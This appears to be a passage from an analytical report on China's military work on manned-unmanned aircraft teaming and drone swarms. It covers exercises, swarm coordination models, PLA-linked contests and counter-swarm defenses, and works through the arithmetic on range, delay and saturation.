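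Software could take over part of the operator's job. The 28th Research Institute of CETC, a state-owned defense electronics group, has developed a simulator in which a program advises the pilot and directs a drone wingman. The pilot can ignore the advice, but the program has more authority over the wingman, which may act before the pilot has checked the order. Engineers can use the simulator to study how often pilots accept the advice and whether it helps them, without risking an aircraft. The simulator can't reproduce every fault of a real data link, so success there would be early evidence at best.

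### Following the target data

In a December 2023 exercise, a GJ-2 drone sent target data to a control tower, which relayed it to a J-16 fighter. This was a simple form of teaming because the two aircraft shared information on one mission, but the J-16 did not command the drone.

The route through the tower requires no new equipment on either aircraft, because a drone such as the GJ-2 already sends its video to the ground and fighters already talk to controllers. People on the ground can also check the target before a fighter attacks it.

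The weaknesses are delay, range and dependence on one place. If it takes 30 seconds to interpret the video and pass on the position, a vehicle moving at 60 kilometers an hour will have gone 500 meters. Range is limited because radio signals travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth curves away. The limit in kilometers is roughly 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in meters. A tower with an antenna at 25 meters can reach a fighter at 10,000 meters from about 430 kilometers away, but only from about 60 kilometers if the fighter descends to 100 meters to avoid radar. An enemy can also bomb the tower or jam either half of the route. If each half works 90 percent of the time, independently of the other, the route works only 81 percent of the time.

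A direct link between the aircraft removes the need for the tower and most of the delay. By the same formula, aircraft at 10,000 and 6,400 meters can reach each other across about 740 kilometers if their radios are powerful enough. But a stealth fighter that transmits can give away its position, so it needs a narrow beam or very short signals, and the drone needs compatible equipment. Jamming can still break the connection, so the drone needs instructions for carrying on, turning back or waiting. The fighter's crew must also do the checks that people in the tower did before. The 2023 exercise tested none of this. It showed that the air force can send a drone's target data to a fighter via the ground, but most of the concepts in PLA writing depend on a fighter commanding drones far from any friendly tower.

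### The 9th Aviation Brigade

A June 2026 CASI study of the PLAAF's 9th Aviation Brigade, which flies the J-20, is the most detailed look at whether ordinary fighter units practice teaming with drones. Its evidence includes a claim by one of the brigade's maintainers and an October 2024 satellite image of a J-20 beside two CH-4 drones. The CH-4 is a propeller aircraft from the same academy as the CH-7.

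A maintainer is well placed to know which aircraft a unit services and which ones fly on the same day, but may know much less about what the crews do together in the air. The image supports the claim because it shows both kinds of aircraft in one place, but only at a single moment on the ground. The CH-4 is far too slow to stay in formation with a J-20, so any teaming would have to resemble the 2023 exercise, with the drone watching an area and the fighter using what it found.

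The study offers alternative explanations for the image, so the evidence does not establish that the brigade has adopted teaming. The drones could have been visiting for unrelated training, for example, or pilots could have been practicing how to detect them. Images showing the same aircraft together month after month would make coincidence less likely, and a pilot's or drone operator's account of a flight would be stronger evidence.

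The study also considers the air force's test and training bases and the two-seat J-20S. The PLAAF learns to use new equipment by developing what it calls combat methods (战法), tested ways of fighting from which units derive their detailed tactics. Test and training bases try out new aircraft and methods, and ordinary brigades then learn and refine them. Drones beside a fighter at a test base would therefore suggest an experiment, whereas regular joint training in a frontline brigade would suggest that a method was spreading. The J-20S would make such a spread more plausible, since it gives a brigade a crew member whose job is to manage drones, but its arrival would not show that the brigade had any drones to manage.

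The GJ-11's combat methods also seem to be at an early stage. A year after the aircraft formally entered service, Sina's *攻击-11首次实弹攻击，首发命中！细节揭秘* (2026), the text of the state television report on the live-fire strike, described the operators as pioneers exploring new methods of unmanned combat.

In April 2025, CASI judged that the PLA's manned-unmanned teaming was rudimentary and less mature than its swarming. Since then, the air force has announced that the GJ-11 is in service, flown it in formation with fighters and fired a live weapon from it. These are advances in the aircraft, but they do little to address the reason for CASI's judgment, because the public record still contains no clear case of a Chinese fighter crew giving a drone a task in flight and using the result.

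The gap between teaming and swarming is plausible because swarms are easier to test. Engineers can fly dozens of small, cheap drones over an empty field, where a collision costs little. A teaming trial needs a fighter, a trained crew and a large drone that the air force trusts to fly near them, so each flight is expensive and a mistake can be fatal.

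## Drone swarms and the contests that develop them

If a drone in a swarm fails, the others detect the loss and divide its work among themselves. Drones at a light show are usually not a swarm, because each flies its own part of a prewritten program, and one that fails leaves a gap. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025), a survey of Chinese military writing, cites Wang Yingxun of the Chinese Society of Aeronautics and Astronautics, who considers swarm algorithms much more complex than the fixed scripts that single drones follow.

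### Four ways to coordinate

CASI uses four models of coordination: central, hierarchical, by consensus, and emergent.

Under central coordination, one controller collects data from every drone and plans for all of them. The plan can be very good because it uses data from the whole swarm. But 200 drones need 200 links to the controller, and the swarm loses its coordination if the enemy destroys or jams the controller.

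A hierarchy spreads the communication load. If the 200 drones form ten groups of 20, each with a leader, the controller is linked only to the ten leaders, and each leader is linked to its 19 followers. There are still 200 links in total, but neither the controller nor any drone handles more than 20 of them. If the enemy shoots down a leader, its group needs a way to select another.

Drones that coordinate by consensus have no leader and exchange information until they agree. One method works like an auction. Suppose drones A, B and C are 4, 6 and 9 kilometers from a radar that one of them should attack. Each broadcasts its distance as a bid, stores the shortest distance it has received and passes it on. C is out of A's radio range, but it receives A's bid through B and drops out. All three now agree that A should attack.

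Drones in a swarm must communicate to reach consensus. If every drone communicates with every other, 200 drones form 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs. If each communicates with only six neighbors, the number falls to 200 × 6 / 2 = 600, but information then has to be relayed from drone to drone. It takes about 16 steps to cross a compact, roughly circular formation of 200 drones. At 50 milliseconds a step, that is 0.8 seconds, in which a drone flying at 30 meters per second covers 24 meters. This delay hardly matters for choosing a target, but it is far too long for avoiding a collision, so each drone has to keep clear of its neighbors by itself.

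In emergent coordination, each drone follows a few simple rules, such as keeping a minimum distance, matching its neighbors' direction and staying near the group, and the drones don't negotiate with each other. The swarm's movement results from these individual reactions, as in a flock of birds. This requires very little communication, and a drone with a good camera might need none. But designers can't easily predict the combined effect of hundreds of local reactions, which is a serious problem if the drones are armed.

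One swarm can combine several models. A controller could assign the targets, for example, while simple local rules keep the drones apart.

### Geese, bees and motherships

PLA writing describes three main swarm concepts. In a goose flock, drones fly in formation behind a leader. A bee swarm relies on large numbers of small, cheap drones. Wu Minwen, a senior colonel who teaches at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), imagines swarms of thousands or tens of thousands, in which the loss of hundreds would not matter. In the mothership concept, a larger aircraft, ship or vehicle carries small drones toward the target and releases them. One Chinese example is the Jiu Tian, a large drone that can release more than 100 smaller ones, according to the news site DroneXL.

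Drone swarms appeal largely because they could overwhelm an enemy's defenses. Ditter describes a 2022 Chinese article that cites simulations by the US Naval Postgraduate School, in which eight drones attacked a destroyer with the Aegis air defense system and an average of 2.8 got through. The ship stopped about five on average, and if that was its limit, about 15 drones would get through in an attack by 20. A real crew might do better with more warning, or worse if the drones arrived from several directions at once.

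### Contests as a way to find technology

PLA experts have complained that China's early drone research was scattered across the armed forces and the defense industry. Contests bring such groups together. The hosts in CSET's survey include a department of the Central Military Commission, NUDT, the logistics force and the Academy of Military Sciences. Entry is often broad. Universities and private firms could enter both the air force's Tianxing Cup and a 2023 contest for unmanned boats.

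Winners of a contest for ultra-low-cost drones may enter procurement lists. The organizers of a 2025 challenge for groups of unmanned aircraft, boats and submarines promised to develop the best technologies further during the 15th Five-Year Plan, which began in 2026, and to give the best equipment priority through a fast-track process. For a small company without contacts in the armed forces, these opportunities could be worth far more than the prize money.

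The air force has a limited role in these contests. The Tianxing Cup is the only one that CSET attributes to the air force by name.

CETC, the state-owned defense electronics group, announced a contest specifically for swarms, called "无人争锋" (roughly "Unmanned Rivalry"). 马, in *中国固定翼无人机集群再创记录 200架协同飞行*, an article for *Global Times*, reported that the first round would take place in June, apparently of 2018, and that dozens of teams had already registered. The rules allowed no human intervention from take-off to landing and no satellite navigation. The drones had to sense their surroundings, identify targets and avoid one another by themselves in three events:

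- In the race, a formation flew through four gates in random positions. Teams scored more for finishing with more drones, in a tighter formation and at a higher speed.
- In the search-and-attack event, the drones looked for targets in a set area, told real ones from decoys and had to hit the real ones. Hitting a decoy cost points.
- The last event covered autonomous recovery, in which drones return and land by themselves, and taking on fuel in the air.

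In the race, a tighter formation earns more points but leaves less room for error. The search event is closer to combat, and its penalty for hitting decoys discourages teams from attacking everything that looks like a target.

CETC's announcement alone does not establish that this is an air force contest. It is probably the same event as the "Uncrewed Supremacy" challenge in CSET's list, whose English name is a plausible translation. That challenge's stated aims are to advance swarm technology, explore new operational concepts and speed the move from laboratory to battlefield. CSET's entry gives no sponsor or Chinese name, so the match is an inference. If it is right, the challenge probably continued well beyond its first round, because CSET's list consists mainly of events from 2023 to 2025.

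### Stopping a swarm

A PLA contest called "Game of Huashan-2023" addressed the opposite problem, defending against small drone swarms. Its notice says traditional defenses cost too much to use against large numbers of cheap drones, so the contest had swarms fight swarms. The live events were precision strike, interception along a route, cooperative encirclement and, only as a demonstration, a face-to-face duel. The organizers evaluated attacks on stationary and moving targets, adaptation to an opponent's moves and the protection of a key site.

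The contests tested different skills. At Huashan, the software received the targets' positions in real time and had to decide how to attack or intercept them. In CETC's contest, the drones had to find and identify the targets themselves. Software that did very well at Huashan could therefore be useless without a good radar network to supply the positions.

The notice for another contest, "Yuanrong Qihang-2023A", gives an unusually frank account of weaknesses in the PLA's defenses against drone swarms. It lists a low level of autonomy and intelligence, poor handling of multiple targets and slow response as current problems. Some of the software that would improve these defenses would also help the PLA's own swarms.

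Slow response matters because defenders have so little time. A propeller drone flying at 185 kilometers an hour covers the last five kilometers to its target in about 97 seconds. A defensive weapon that needs five seconds to find, hit and check each target can deal with 19 drones in that time. Against 200 drones, the defender would need at least 11 such weapons, even if none missed and no two aimed at the same drone.

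Chinese researchers therefore want to begin defending much earlier. A May 2024 article, which Ditter summarizes, proposes attacking the launchers with long-range artillery while the swarm is still more than 200 kilometers away. Between 200 and 50 kilometers, the defenders would jam the drones' communications and fire air defense missiles. Microwave weapons, lasers, guns and armed drones would take over at closer range, and smoke and dummy targets would confuse any drones that got within five kilometers.

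A national youth contest includes an event in which student teams use ground equipment to detect, identify and intercept a group of drones, according to rules issued by 中国航空学会、中国兵工学会 (2025), China's aeronautics and ordnance societies. Judges score the hit rate and the time taken. More than 200 teams from 106 universities competed in 2025, according to DroneXL, which credits the Central Military Commission's mobilization branch with organizing the scenarios. The rules, however, name the two societies as hosts and list the political bureau of the commission's mobilization department only as one of three guiding bodies; the air force is not among the organizers.

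### From 67 drones to 200

CETC led the early demonstrations as well. In November 2016 it presented a formation of 67 small fixed-wing drones, developed with Tsinghua University and a private company, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Swarms at War*. The drones communicated through a network without a center. Such a network is harder to destroy, but it can also carry the orders of a single controller, so its use doesn't show who made the decisions. CETC then raised the record to 200 fixed-wing drones, as 马 reported when CETC announced its contest.

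A swarm also has to get into the air quickly. In a CETC test that Chinese researchers described in 2020, a truck launched fixed-wing drones from a battery of 48 tubes, and a helicopter released others in flight. The drones changed formation, watched the ground and practiced precision strikes. In May 2021 state television reported a test of a new CETC launcher that could send up to 200 drones into the air. That figure was the launcher's capacity and doesn't show how many drones flew in the test or coordinated in the air. Wang Mingliang, a professor at the Air Force Command College, called the test a very important step toward a "true swarm", which implies that the PLA did not yet have one.

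The technology has since become a product called Atlas, a swarm system shown in state media footage from March 2026 with CETC's logo on its launch vehicle. According to EurAsian Times (2026), each launch vehicle carries 48 drones and one command vehicle controls up to 96. A swarm of 200 would therefore need five launch vehicles and three command vehicles. The separate command vehicles suggest central or hierarchical coordination, although the drones may also coordinate some actions directly with each other.

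In an NUDT test that state television broadcast in January 2026, one operator directed more than 200 fixed-wing drones, more than twice the number that an Atlas command vehicle can control. The drones took off from several vehicles at once. They could reportedly switch between reconnaissance, decoy and strike roles by negotiating with one another, which would be coordination by consensus. Xiang Xiaojia, an NUDT researcher, said the drones could plan their own routes and keep searching an area even under jamming.

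NUDT is part of the PLA but not of the air force. DroneXL points out that the operator was supervising automated processes, not flying 200 aircraft. It adds that the test almost certainly took place in controlled conditions, with clear skies and a known area. Its account gives no figures for the strength of the jamming or the number of drones that completed their tasks, so it is impossible to say how well the swarm would stay coordinated against an enemy.

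In reported exercises, the PLA's ground forces use swarms more often than its air force does. In July 2021 state television showed an amphibious brigade of the army's 73rd Group Army using a swarm to lead a simulated attack on an island. The drones were small rotary-wing aircraft that located the enemy before the troops attacked. A Chinese weapons magazine later wrote that some of them also jammed the enemy or carried out suicide attacks. Such drones suit army units that need to scout nearby terrain, but they lack the speed and range for most air force missions. The air force is more visible in swarm research. In 2022 a Chinese ordnance journal named the Air Force Engineering University as one of the main institutions in the field.

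### Objections and remedies

PLA researchers have doubts about swarms too, beginning with the size of the drones. Small drones are slow and can't carry much. Matching the weapons load of one GJ-2 would take 14 drones with 36-kilogram warheads, and at 185 kilometers an hour they would need more than two and a half hours to fly 500 kilometers. A mobile missile launcher could be far away by then. Larger drones fly farther and carry more, but they cost too much to lose in large numbers.

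Motherships are one remedy, since they carry small drones for most of the journey. But a mothership is a valuable target, and it has to release its drones before it comes within range of enemy missiles. In *UAV swarms and their takeoff method for high-end warfare*, Zhang and Dong (2025) recommend medium fixed-wing drones as a compromise on size. These would weigh more than 150 kilograms at take-off, have folding wings and leave a launch box one after another. The foreign models they compare include Iran's Shahed-136, which weighs 200 kilograms and can fly more than 1,000 kilometers. The difficult parts are getting the wings to unfold reliably and the propeller to engage with the engine once the drone is outside the box. Zhang and Dong cite Chinese patents from 2020 and 2022 for both mechanisms.

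In a 2024 study, a team led by PLA engineer Chen Huijie simulated a drone blockade of an island shaped roughly like Taiwan. Once the force was large and varied enough to control the island and the surrounding waters, adding more or better drones did not necessarily improve the result. This suggests that planners could limit costs by finding that threshold, but the threshold depends on the simulation's assumptions about the island's defenses.

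Jamming is a more basic problem, because a swarm that can't communicate may become useless. Wu recommends giving each subgroup its own encryption and changing it constantly. This would keep an enemy from reading or faking the swarm's messages, but it would not keep a jammer from drowning them out. Short links between neighbors offer better protection. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so the signal from a neighbor 100 meters away is 40,000 times as strong as one from an equally powerful transmitter 20 kilometers away. A jammer that easily cuts the swarm off from its ground station may therefore fail to cut the drones off from one another.

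The youth contest also includes cheap drones that receive commands through an optical fiber, which is immune to radio jamming. But the fiber ties each drone to its own operator, which defeats the purpose of a swarm. NUDT's solution is to let the drones carry on without outside instructions. Nobody can then call off an attack while the jamming lasts, unless the designers have made the drones hold fire when they lose contact.

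Even with perfect communications, a swarm can overload its commander. Suppose that 10 of 200 drones need a human decision at the same moment, and that each decision takes 30 seconds. The last drone would wait five minutes, during which it could fly 15 kilometers. Wu proposes leaving most of the information processing to algorithms, so the commander sets goals and the software divides up the work. He also warns that an enemy might decipher the algorithms. An opponent who knew how the drones chose their targets could place decoys where they would attract the whole swarm.
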